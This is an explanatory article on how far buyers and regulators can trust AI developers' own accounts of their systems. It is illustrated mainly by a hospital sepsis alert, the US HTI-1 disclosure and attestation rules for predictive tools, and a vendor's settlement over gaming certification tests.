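# Vendor self-reporting and independent verification of AI systems

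## What developers report and what others can check

In vendor self-reporting, the company that builds an AI system also supplies the main account of what the system does, how well it works and where it fails. Independent verification is a check of that account by someone the company does not control, using evidence the company did not select. Most organisations that buy AI, and most regulators, rely on self-reporting. Health software in the United States has the longest record of this arrangement. A federal agency has run a certification programme for it since 2010, and in 2025 it began requiring vendors to disclose specified facts about their predictive tools.

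### A hospital and a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want software that detects sepsis early.

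A hospital would most likely get such a model from the company that already supplies its electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores patient records and handles alerts and orders. Epic Systems, one of the largest EHR vendors, offers a model that gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold.

The hospital's evidence that the alert works comes mostly from Epic. For the second version of the model, released in 2022, the company has reported an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk) of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for those figures. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version, but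 no outside team had published a test of it across several health systems. A hospital can test the model on its own patients before switching it on, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

### Reading the vendor's number

A small invented example shows what an AUC of 0.85 means and what it does not measure. An AUC of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the alerts are right.

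Suppose a ward has ten patients, two of whom will develop sepsis. The model gives those two patients scores of 80 and 40. The other eight get 60, 50, 45, 30, 20, 20, 10 and 5. If the hospital sets the alert to fire above 55, it fires twice, for the patients at 80 and 60. It catches one of the two sepsis cases, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases that the alert catches) is 50%. One of its two alerts is correct, so its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is also 50%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 35, the alert fires five times. Sensitivity rises to 100% and positive predictive value falls to 40%.

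The AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank patients, regardless of the hospital's threshold. Each patient who develops sepsis is paired with each patient who does not, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. Here that is 13 of 16 pairs, or about 0.81. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

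Suppose the same model were used on a ward where sepsis is rarer, with two cases again but sixteen other patients instead of eight, and the same spread of scores. The AUC would still be 0.81, and a threshold of 35 would still catch both cases. But the alert would fire eight times and be correct only a quarter of the time, so nurses would get more false alarms from the same model.

The Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis tool from the company Bayesian Health. In its test data, as summarized by Innolitics (2026), the tool had a sensitivity of 79.4% and a positive predictive value of 11.7%, in a population where about 3% had sepsis. Fewer than one flag in eight was correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable for catching most cases, but a hospital cannot judge the tradeoff from an AUC. *Transforming sepsis management* makes the same point about the field in general, that clinical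 use calls for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold where the alert will fire.

### Why the regulators may not have tested it

Two federal agencies deal with hospital software, and a buyer could easily assume that one of them has checked the alert.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs EHR certification. The HITECH Act of 2009 gave ONC that task, and Medicare and Medicaid then paid hospitals and doctors to adopt and use certified records, as ONC's *Certification Programs & Policy* explains. ONC describes the programme as voluntary. Vendors have no legal duty to take part, but the description is commercially misleading because Medicare's Promoting Interoperability programmes, which grew out of those early payments, still require hospitals to use certified software. More than 96% of US hospitals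 and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

Vendors choose which criteria to certify for. A testing laboratory then runs the tests, and a certifying body (a private organisation that ONC authorises) issues the certificate and is supposed to keep checking the product afterwards. According to ONC's *Certification Process*, the criteria cover standards and functions, such as whether the software can export a patient's record. A hospital can therefore learn from a certificate that its EHR has certain features, but not how often the sepsis alert is right. ONC's latest rule also narrows the programme, cutting 14 criteria and revising seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

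The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does examine whether medical devices work, and software can count as a device. In 2016, however, Congress took some decision support out of that category through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that explains how the agency reads the law, lists four conditions, all of which a tool must meet to escape device review:

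- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns from monitors and similar equipment
- it works with medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient
- it lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

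Many predictive tools inside EHRs meet these conditions, or come close enough that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against them. The second group includes software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight, because the agency thinks a clinician with an urgent decision to make is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning behind a recommendation.

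On that reading a sepsis alert is a device, and in 2022 the FDA gave software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example. MedTech Dive pointed out at the time that Epic and its competitor Cerner already had sepsis tools in use, neither with FDA clearance. The agency has since authorised products from other companies. Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* (2024) describes the first, a Prenosis product authorised in April 2024. A buyer should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from the absence of a review, because the law may exempt the tool, or the FDA may regard it as a device and not have acted.

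### Forms of assurance

A buyer can get more than a sales presentation in several ways, which differ mainly in who produces the evidence. The table lists them from most to least reliant on the developer.

| Form of assurance | Who produces the evidence | What the buyer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The developer, on topics it chooses | The contents, and whatever the developer left out |
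| Required disclosure | The developer, on topics that a rule sets | That the answers are true and specific enough to use |
| Self-attestation | The developer, in a formal statement that it meets a requirement | That the statement is true, though a regulator can hold the signatory to it |
| Certification against a test script | A laboratory, following steps that the developer knows in advance | How the product behaves outside the script |
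| External validation | Usually researchers or the buyer, with data from a place or time not used to build the model | That the result carries over to other sites and later versions |
| Audit with access to internal records | An auditor who can read the developer's own test results and documents | The auditor's competence and independence |

The order describes control over the evidence and is only a rough guide to usefulness. A buyer will learn more about an alert's accuracy from a validation study at a similar hospital than from any certificate. An audit can uncover an unfavourable test that the developer never published, which a validation study cannot do. Some cases fit two rows, such as when a developer runs its own validation at a new hospital, where the data are external but the tester is not.

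The best-known form of voluntary disclosure is the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after researchers had found that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components publish to show how a part performs under set test conditions. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

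The main demand is that developers break results down by group instead of reporting one average. In a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs, a larger share of the "smiling" labels was wrong for older men than for other groups. An overall score would have hidden this difference. A second sample card covers a tool that rates comments as toxic. Its first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Some users had discovered this, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that routine cards might have let the developer find it sooner. The same card lists the tool's training data as proprietary.

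Developers adopted the format widely enough that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse about 32,000 model cards. The format's inventors acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that any standard format could prevent misleading results, intended or not, so they recommended using other tools as well, including third-party audits.

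Required disclosure takes the choice of topics away from the developer. The ONC rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give its users 31 facts about the tool, though the developer still wrote the answers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the requirement, which applied until the agency published a repeal in October 2026.

### Cheap evidence and selected evidence

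Buyers and regulators have good reason to start with the developer's statement. The developer already has the model, the data and the test results, and can write them up with little effort. An outsider has to obtain or recreate them. Wong and colleagues needed four health systems, 227,091 patient encounters and an agreed clinical definition of sepsis to test one model, and they could begin collecting data only after each site had installed it. Few hospitals could do that for every tool they are offered, and for a new product the vendor's account may be the only information available.

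The developer also chooses which hospitals to test in, which months to cover, what threshold and measure to use, and what counts as a case. A vendor can test at ten hospitals and publish only the three best results, all of them accurate. Such choices can also skew results when the vendor acts in good faith. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, but a University of Michigan team measured 0.63. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of analyzing its data incorrectly. According to the university, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed, although hospitals buy an alert to catch cases doctors haven't noticed.

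That disagreement is easier to describe with four separate questions than by asking only whether the vendor's statement is honest. Is the statement complete? An AUC reported without a positive predictive value is incomplete, even if the AUC is correct. Is the statement true, in the sense that someone with the developer's data and methods would get the same figure? Does it hold where the system will be used, with that hospital's patients, record-keeping and threshold? And does anyone act on it, by declining to buy, changing the threshold or switching the tool off?

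A statement can pass any of these tests and fail the others, and no single form of assurance covers them all. Disclosure rules mostly address completeness. Access to internal records is the surest way to establish whether a statement is true, and local validation is the surest way to find out whether a result holds on a given ward. Even full and accurate evidence protects patients only if clinicians or purchasing committees read it and act on it.

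The four questions apply equally to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When they release a major new model, these companies usually publish a system card, which is longer than a model card and covers tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The developer chooses and runs most of the tests and writes the report, sometimes with contributions from outside testers. Checking whether the results hold in use is harder for these models than for a hospital's sepsis model, which predicts one condition and can eventually be checked against the number of patients who developed it. People use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never tested, and some of the harms that a system card is meant to address have not yet happened anywhere.

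## What the US rule made vendors disclose about predictive tools

The requirement to describe predictive tools came from a federal rule called HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability). ONC released the rule on 13 December 2023, according to *HHS ONC Issues Final Rule Health Data Technology and Interoperability*, a notice from AAMC, an association of US medical schools. The requirement is in a single certification criterion for "decision support interventions", 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). These are features that help people make decisions while they use the record, such as alerts, reminders and suggested orders.

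Certified software has had to include some decision support since 2010. Since 2012 it has also had to show users the source of its advice, for example by citing a clinical guideline. This works for reminders based on a written rule, but a model trained on patient records may have no guideline to cite. In the preamble to the final rule, ONC (2024) explained that clinicians and others increasingly relied on such models, and that EHR vendors were building them and delivering them to users. The agency therefore set a list of 13 facts, which it calls source attributes, for rule-based tools and 31 for predictive ones.

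Vendors had until 31 December 2024 to adopt the criterion. After that, a product without it no longer met the definition of a "Base EHR", the minimum set of functions for a certified record. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023), a set of slides on the proposal, notes that Medicare payment policy refers to this definition. A vendor that skipped the criterion would have found it hard to sell to hospitals.

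### Which tools the rule covered

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), the agency's guide to certifying for the criterion, gives the legal definition of a predictive tool. The term covers technology that supports decisions by using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". Its output can be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

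A tool counts under this definition only if it learned from data. A body mass index calculator, which divides weight by height squared, does not count, and neither does the SOFA index, an organ failure score that experts devised by consensus. A sepsis model trained on data from past patients does. So do language models that draft clinical notes or route patients' messages to the right member of staff, because the definition applies regardless of how risky the use is. These examples come from ONC's (2024) resource guide for developers. The agency excluded models trained on unlabelled data because their developers could not have described them in the terms that many of the attributes require. It included language models because ordinary text provides its own labels, so a developer can compare the model's predicted word with the actual next word.

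Vendors decided whether their own tools met the definition of a predictive tool, and ONC did not assess individual cases. A vendor that classified a borderline tool as rule-based would have had to disclose fewer facts.

Vendors had to fill in the attributes only for tools "supplied by" them "as part of" their certified products. ONC read "supplied by" to mean that the vendor had taken on stewardship and accountability for the tool, whoever wrote it. It read "as part of" to mean that the vendor had explicitly offered its customers the technical means to use the tool. Tools from a vendor's subsidiary counted as the vendor's own.

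Suppose a hospital runs three sepsis models. The EHR vendor built one, a start-up sold the hospital another, and the hospital's own analysts wrote the third. All three use the same patient records and show their scores on the same screen. Under the rule, the vendor had to describe only its own model. For the other two, it had to provide empty fields that the hospital could fill in if it wished, but neither the start-up nor the analysts had to write anything. If the vendor had signed a contract to include the start-up's model in its product, it would have had to describe that model too.

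### The 31 attributes

ONC arranged the 31 attributes in nine groups. For 11 of the attributes, the rule expressly allowed a vendor to state that the information was not available.

| Group | What the vendor had to describe | Attributes | Of these, vendor could mark unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer and contact details, source of funding, what the output is and what type it is | 4 | 0 |
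| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Cautions | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Development and inputs | Criteria for including patients in the training data, use of demographic and social variables, how representative the data are, how relevant they are to the place of use | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness process | Approach to making the output fair; approaches to reducing bias | 2 | 0 |
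| External validation process | Where outside testing took place, who did it, how representative the patients were, how the test worked | 4 | 4 |
| Performance measures | Validity and fairness in data from the training source; the same two in outside data; studies of the effect on patients | 5 | 3 |
| Maintenance | How and how often someone monitors validity and fairness; results for both in local data | 4 | 2 |
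| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | 2 | 2 |

The first three groups resemble the opening of a model card. One purpose field covers the tool's role in a decision, and ONC gives informing, augmenting and replacing clinical management as examples. A hospital would want to supervise a tool that replaces a clinician's decision much more closely than one that only informs it.

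When describing a model's development and inputs, the vendor had to state whether the model used any of nine variables: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status assessments. It also had to describe how well the training patients represented the relevant groups. ONC let vendors of language models that take in only free text state that most of these variables were not in the training data. That answer could mislead a reader, because doctors often mention a patient's race, language or living conditions in their notes.

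The fairness process group covers the developer's methods, such as how it looked for bias. The results belong under performance measures, where "validity" broadly means how accurate the outputs are. ONC did not prescribe a measure for validity or fairness, or set any minimum score, so a vendor could enter an AUC and nothing else.

The only performance results that vendors had to provide were from tests on data from the same source as the training data. Results from other hospitals and evidence that patients did better were among the 11 attributes that a vendor could mark as unavailable. A vendor whose model had never been tested elsewhere could therefore comply by saying it had no outside results. A buyer would still learn something from that answer, but "not available" could mean either that nobody had run a test or that the vendor did not have the results.

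ONC also loosened the requirements for the other 20. Its May 2024 resource guide let a vendor state that information was unavailable and could not be recreated. ONC's examples were models from published research, such as a common calculator for heart disease risk, where the vendor might never have had the training data. In September 2024 ONC went further and told vendors to enter "Unknown" wherever they lacked the information, which it expected mostly with tools built many years earlier. Vendors were to use "due diligence" before giving that answer, and to replace it if they later found the information. The guidance did not specify what due diligence involved.

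### Who could read and edit the entries

The software had to show the attributes in plain language to what the rule calls "a limited set of identified users", whom each hospital chose. A hospital could include front-line clinicians or restrict access to a few administrators. The rule did not require vendors to publish the attributes, so it gave no right to see them to patients, researchers or hospitals comparing products before buying.

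The same users could also change the entries and add fields. ONC gave the example of a hospital that retests a model after three months without telling the vendor. Its staff could replace the old local result with the new one. Vendors were not responsible for the accuracy of anything their customers wrote.

From January 2025, vendors had to keep reviewing their entries and update them "as necessary". For instance, if a vendor knew that someone had tested its model for fairness at a customer's hospital, it had to add the result. ONC set no fixed interval for these reviews and left vendors to work out the form's layout with their customers.

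### The risk management duty

ONC thought that facts about a model were not enough, and that users also needed to know how competently its developer managed risk. The rule therefore required a vendor to apply three practices to each predictive tool it supplied:

- analysing possible harms relating to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy
- taking steps to reduce the risks it had identified
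- setting policies and controls for governance, including how it acquired, managed and used data.

Vendors could choose their own methods. ONC pointed them to a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, but did not require it. Vendors could also apply more rigour to some tools than to others. A vendor that included another company's model in its product did not have to review that company's risk management information.

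The only document the vendor had to make public was a summary of these practices. Anyone had to be able to open it through a link without registering or taking any other extra step. The vendor decided how much detail to include and could leave out code and how it had tuned the model and selected the input variables. ONC described this as a way to inform potential users without exposing proprietary information. A vendor could thus state in its summary that it tests its models for bias without giving any results.

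### What the certifying body examined

A buyer might assume that someone opened the form and compared it with the vendor's evidence before issuing a certificate. ONC did not require that. The testing section of its guide states that "the testing approach for this criterion is satisfied by attestation". It then gives the certifying body one task, which settles the matter:

> "The ONC-ACB verifies the health IT developer attests conformance"

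An ONC-ACB, the agency's abbreviation for a certifying body, only had to confirm that the vendor had formally stated that it complied. It did not have to establish that the entries were true, or even open the software to see whether the 31 fields were there. According to the resource guide, ONC had "no test tool, test procedure, or any requirements for testing" for the criterion. The previous decision support criterion had worked the same way.

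ONC also allowed certifying bodies to ask for additional documents to support the attestation. Before issuing a certificate, the certifying bodies had to review the risk management summary, and they had to post the summary on the public list of certified products. Vendors had to show that they had involved users in designing the new functions, although they could often resubmit usability tests from the older criterion. They also had to submit plans and results for "real world testing" of decision support in use. The programme gives vendors wide latitude in designing those tests, and the criterion did not require them to compare a model's accuracy with the figures on the form.

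ONC said openly in its 2023 slides that "the decision support intervention does not get certified". The certificate is for the software that supports it. The resource guide adds that the requirements were "not aimed at approving or guaranteeing the quality" of predictive tools.

### A form for an invented sepsis tool

The following entries describe an invented product, the Harbour Sepsis Score, which an EHR vendor supplies with its software. The right-hand column shows what a reader would need to check each entry.

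| Field | Invented entry | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Warns ward staff that an adult may develop sepsis within six hours; informs their judgement | The form |
| Cautions | Do not use for children or in intensive care | The form |
| Training data | 400,000 adult admissions to five teaching hospitals, 2016 to 2019 | Vendor's records |
| Relevance to place of use | Patients are typical of US hospitals | Hospital's own data |
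| Input variables | Uses age and sex; does not use race | Vendor's records |
| Fairness process | Developer compared error rates by race and sex, then adjusted the model | Vendor's records |
| External validation | Vendor's staff tested the tool at two community hospitals | The form for who ran the test; vendor's records for whether it ran others |
| Performance, training source | AUC 0.84; sensitivity 70% and specificity 90% at the alert threshold; 6% of patients had sepsis | Vendor's records |
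| Performance, outside data | AUC 0.79 | Vendor's records |
| Effect on patients | Not available | The form, for the gap itself |
| Validity in local data | Not available | Hospital's own data |
| Monitoring and updates | Vendor reviews accuracy every quarter and updates the model once a year | Vendor's records |

A purchasing committee could rule the product out from this form alone if the hospital wanted an alert for its intensive care unit. The committee could also see that the vendor had tested its own tool, that the AUC was lower at hospitals not used for training, and that the vendor could cite no study showing that patients benefited.

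The committee could also estimate how many false alarms to expect from the alert's specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. Among 1,000 patients like those in the vendor's test data, 60 would have sepsis and the alert would catch 42 of them. It would also fire for 94 of the 940 patients without sepsis, so 31% of its 136 alerts would be correct. If only 2% of the hospital's own patients developed sepsis, the alert would catch 14 of 20 cases per 1,000 patients and fire wrongly for 98 of the other 980, so only one alert in eight would be correct.

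This estimate assumes that sensitivity and specificity would be the same at the new hospital, and the lower AUC on outside data is a reason to doubt that. The hospital would have to test the model on its own patients to find out. The committee can make even this estimate only because the hypothetical vendor disclosed more than the rule required.

Several important entries can be checked only against the vendor's records. If the vendor had entered only the better two of four outside tests, it would have broken the rule's requirement for complete and up-to-date information, but readers could not have told from the form. The certifying body would also have missed the omission unless it had chosen to ask for the records.

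### Why ONC left the judgement to users

In the final rule, ONC said it aimed to give users the information to decide, "based on their own judgment", whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe (FAVES). Researchers and industry groups were already working on model cards, "nutrition labels" and algorithm audits, but had not agreed on how to measure these five qualities. ONC thought it too early to set its own measures or pass marks, especially for a new technology with large potential benefits. It hoped that a common set of fields would give others something to build on and encourage developers to evaluate their models more often.

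ONC set no thresholds for the five qualities, but a group of 28 health care providers and insurers published working definitions at about the same time. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, reproduces them. A fair model shows no prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group, and an appropriate one suits its setting and patients. A valid model has proved accurate in both internal and external data. An effective model has shown a benefit in real conditions, and a safe one has no known unacceptable risks and probably does more good than harm. A user therefore needs results from external data to judge validity and results from real-world use to judge effectiveness. ONC let vendors mark both as unavailable, so a vendor could satisfy the rule and still leave users unable to make the judgement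 it was meant to support.

Most commenters on the proposal supported its aims. A minority opposed the criterion, and ONC summarised their arguments without naming them. Some thought it was too early to regulate machine learning in this field. ONC replied that it was a good time to act because EHR vendors were already supplying many such tools.

Others argued that ONC lacked the authority to set requirements for predictive tools, especially for software outside the certification programme. ONC answered that Congress had defined a qualified electronic record as one able to "provide clinical decision support", and had set no limits on what kind. But it gave way on outside software. It had proposed to cover any predictive tool that certified software "enabled or interfaced with", and the final rule covered only tools that the vendor supplied. This met the objection, but it also left out the start-up's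 model and the hospital's own model in the earlier example, which might affect the same patients. ONC also dropped a proposed attestation about predictive tools and a requirement for detailed risk management documents.

Commenters also asked for more time, and some suggested a separate criterion for predictive tools with a later deadline. ONC refused because the technology was changing quickly and much of the new criterion resembled the old one. It postponed the deadlines for nearly every other part of HTI-1 so that vendors could concentrate on the new criterion.

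Mintz also describes a concern that the rule would duplicate the FDA's oversight of software that counts as a medical device. ONC kept such software within the rule, replying that it had coordinated with the FDA and that a manufacturer with FDA authorisation would already have most of the information the form required. ONC also suggested that the attributes could help show whether a tool met the conditions for avoiding device review.

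ONC had also proposed that certified software let users record how they responded to decision support, and let hospitals export those records for analysis. Commenters feared that this would clutter screens and reduce alerts to yes-or-no questions. Some asked ONC to limit the requirement to rule-based tools, and it did. Certified software therefore had to let a nurse give feedback on a reminder that follows a guideline, but it did not have to do so for a sepsis prediction. A record of ignored sepsis alerts could have helped a hospital judge the vendor's figures.

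Some commenters thought the proposal was too weak and wanted developers to be accountable for their tools. One pointed out that the proposal did not require tests for equity across patient groups. ONC replied that before relying on a model, users would be able to see whether its developer had tested it adequately. It also said that the rule did not require any user to read the attributes, although some users might have separate duties under anti-discrimination law.

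## How health record software is certified and how vendors cheated

Certifying bodies took a vendor's word that it met the disclosure rule for predictive tools. Other parts of an EHR have to pass a test in which someone from outside the company watches the software perform a task, though ONC has let vendors' statements replace many of these tests. A hospital might reasonably put more trust in the parts that are tested, but the Justice Department has accused several vendors of passing tests with software that lacked the functions being tested.

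### From test procedure to certificate

Suppose the invented vendor behind the Harbour Sepsis Score wants to certify its whole record system. One requirement is that the software identify each medicine by its code in a standard vocabulary, so that a pharmacy or another hospital sees the same drug the doctor chose.

The vendor first downloads ONC's test procedure, which sets out what the tester will ask for and what counts as a pass. ONC publishes these procedures so that vendors know what to build and every laboratory applies the same test, but this also lets the vendor's engineers rehearse for the test.

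The vendor then hires a testing laboratory that ONC has authorised. The vendor's own staff usually run the software with fictitious patients while the tester watches, often over a shared screen, and compares the results with the expected ones. The vendor chooses which version to show, and the laboratory does not normally read the code or check that customers receive the same version.

A certifying body reviews the laboratory's results and the vendor's other documents, then issues the certificate. The vendor chooses and pays this body too, which could discourage it from being strict. Researchers have measured the effects of this arrangement in other industries. The product then appears on a public website, the Certified Health IT Product List, where a hospital can look up which criteria each version meets. When the hospital reports to Medicare, it gives a number from this site to show that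 it uses certified software.

ONC uses the term "surveillance" for the checks a certifying body makes after it certifies a product. Much of this work is reactive, meaning that the body investigates after a complaint or another sign of trouble. *ONC New*, a notice from SLI Compliance, which tests and certifies health software, explains how reactive surveillance applied to the older decision support criterion. ONC had already made decision support a priority in these investigations. It then asked certifying bodies to check specifically whether users could open the source attributes for rule-based tools, and let each body decide how to collect the evidence.

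A false accuracy figure was unlikely to prompt such an investigation, because hospital staff had no easy way to recognise one and complain.

ONC can also review a product directly, for example when a fault might endanger patients, and can suspend or terminate its certificate. The agency used its discretion not to exercise this power against vendors whose only failing was missing an HTI-1 deadline of 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025).

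### Where a statement replaced the test

In 2017 ONC let vendors certify many criteria by self-declaration, without a laboratory test. ONC wanted laboratories to focus on criteria for exchanging data between systems, where one vendor's mistake can disrupt another vendor's product. It also stopped enforcing the requirement that certifying bodies inspect a random sample of certified products.

Both changes saved vendors and certifying bodies time and money. But the loss of random inspections matters, because reactive surveillance starts only after somebody notices a fault and reports it, and a vendor that hides a fault is trying to prevent that.

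After certification, a vendor attests twice a year, under conditions Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act, that it has met its continuing duties, such as not obstructing the exchange of patients' records. ONC can hold the vendor accountable if the attestation later proves false. But a certifying body can test little of what the attestation contains, so in practice somebody else has to discover the falsehood.

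Laboratory tests don't show whether software works with live data at customers' sites, so ONC introduced real world testing. Each year the vendor wrote a plan, ran the tests and published the results. It chose the sites and measures itself. ONC (2024) extended the requirement to decision support.

That requirement did not last long. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*, a commentary from a certifying body, mentions that ONC had recently told vendors it no longer expected them to submit plans. HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that ONC proposed in December 2025 and finalised in October 2026, abolishes the plans altogether, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter. Vendors will have to report results only for certain data interfaces, the connections through which outside programs read a record or ask an insurer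 to approve a treatment. *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, describes similar limits in the proposal. The remaining criteria do not include decision support.

Reed Smith also says the proposal would cut back a separate requirement that vendors report statistics on how customers use certified functions. It would keep only one measure, on the use of outside apps. ONC had already announced in April 2025 that it would not enforce most of the others.

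Usability testing is changing too. A criterion called "safety-enhanced design" had required vendors to test functions that could harm patients, such as ordering drugs, with the kinds of people who would use them, and to submit the results. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists this criterion for removal. ONC kept it in the final rule, but Gayed reports that vendors will attest to meeting it and no longer have to submit test results. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, writes that regulators "held the line on usability". Both accounts can be right, since the criterion remains but vendors need less evidence to meet it.

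### Certified products with missing paperwork

The Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general audited the programme in 2014 and found that ONC had not made sure the organisations certifying records had procedures for rechecking products after certification or for training their staff. The auditors also thought that the security tests left out common problems, such as weak passwords. The audit covered the programme's temporary first phase, which ONC had replaced by the time the report came out, so the findings are limited evidence about later surveillance.

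Raj Ratwani and colleagues at MedStar Health, a hospital group, examined the certificates in a September 2015 *JAMA* study of user-centred design, which means building software around its users' needs and testing it on them during development. ONC required vendors to attest that they used such a process, as Medical Xpress' *Lack of adherence to usability testing standards for electronic health record products* (2015) explains. Vendors also had to name the process and report their usability test results.

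McCann's *Many ONC-certified EHRs actually fail to meet certification standards* describes a study that started from 50 of the largest vendors certified under the 2014 requirements. Of the 41 vendors whose reports the researchers analysed, 34% had not met the requirement to state their design process. Another 46% used an industry standard, and 15% used a process of their own.

The tests were often small or used the wrong people. Health Data Management's *EHR Vendors Not Meeting ONC Usability Testing Standards* gives the figures:

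- 63% of vendors tested their software on fewer than 15 users, the recommended minimum
- 17% used no physicians to test systems intended for physicians
- 12% gave too little detail for a reader to tell whether any physicians took part.

Tests with few users can miss common mistakes. If a confusing drug-ordering screen causes one doctor in ten to make a mistake, a test with five doctors has a 41% chance of including at least one who makes it, and a test with 15 has a 79% chance. A vendor that tests five doctors may truthfully report no errors, even if the screen will cause errors every day in a large hospital.

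The missing design statements are a more serious finding than the tests with fewer than fifteen users. Fifteen was a recommendation, so a vendor that tested ten had not necessarily broken a rule. The missing statements reflect badly on the certifying bodies as well as the vendors, because anyone reading the document could see that the statement was absent, and the certifying body had issued the certificate anyway.

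Ratwani and colleagues suggested that poor adherence to the standards might be a major reason why clinicians find EHRs hard to use. Their study could not establish this because it examined vendors' reports but did not measure whether vendors with worse reports had worse products. They called for ONC to enforce its existing standards and for closer scrutiny of vendors' design processes. If Gayed's account of the final rule is correct, ONC has instead loosened its requirements, and vendors will no longer have to submit the test results the study used, which will make the study harder to repeat.

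### Sixteen drug codes

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of EHRs, and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit over the kind of drug-code test that the invented vendor faced above. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes the allegation. Certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the certification test used only 16 codes. The company allegedly knew these codes in advance and typed them directly into its software, so the tester would ask for a code, see the right answer and record a pass.

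The method worked because the tester used the same codes every time. If the tester had instead drawn 16 codes at random from a vocabulary of thousands on the day of the test, a product containing only 16 preset codes would almost certainly have failed on the first request. Even a product that covered half the vocabulary would have had one chance in 65,536 of answering all 16 correctly.

Even if the 16 test codes had been chosen at random, a product that lacked 1% of all the codes would still have passed 85% of the time. A tester would need about 300 random codes to have a 95% chance of finding a missing one. Testing that many by hand would be tedious, but a computer could do it in seconds.

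The government also alleged problems that could have affected patients more directly. In certain situations, the software did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for drug interactions. Its audit log, which should show who did what in a record, was inaccurate. The software also failed to meet requirements meant to let doctors move patients' data to another vendor's product, which would have made it harder for a dissatisfied customer to leave.

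In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, health IT expert Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and said the vendor had "figured out a way to beat the process". The comparison fits the drug codes well, because in both cases engineers knew exactly what the tester would measure and made the product perform well on those measurements.

eClinicalWorks described the matter more mildly. In Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, the company said that it had cooperated fully with an investigation that "centered on technical certification requirements", and that it would strengthen its compliance programme. Drug interaction checks are a technical requirement, but they exist to stop doctors from prescribing dangerous combinations.

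### How a false certificate became a federal case

The fraud case against eClinicalWorks depended on the federal payments for adopting electronic records, because cheating on a certification test is not automatically a fraud against the government. To receive the payments, a practice had to use certified software and meet conditions on how it was used. A doctor who bought eClinicalWorks' product would tell the government, in good faith, that it was certified. According to the complaint, the company had obtained the certification falsely, so the doctor's claim was false too, and the company had caused the doctor to submit it.

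The False Claims Act makes a company liable for causing false claims in this way, and lets the government recover up to three times its losses plus penalties. Private individuals can also sue on the government's behalf, in what are called qui tam suits, and keep part of the money recovered. The government can take over such a suit, as it did here.

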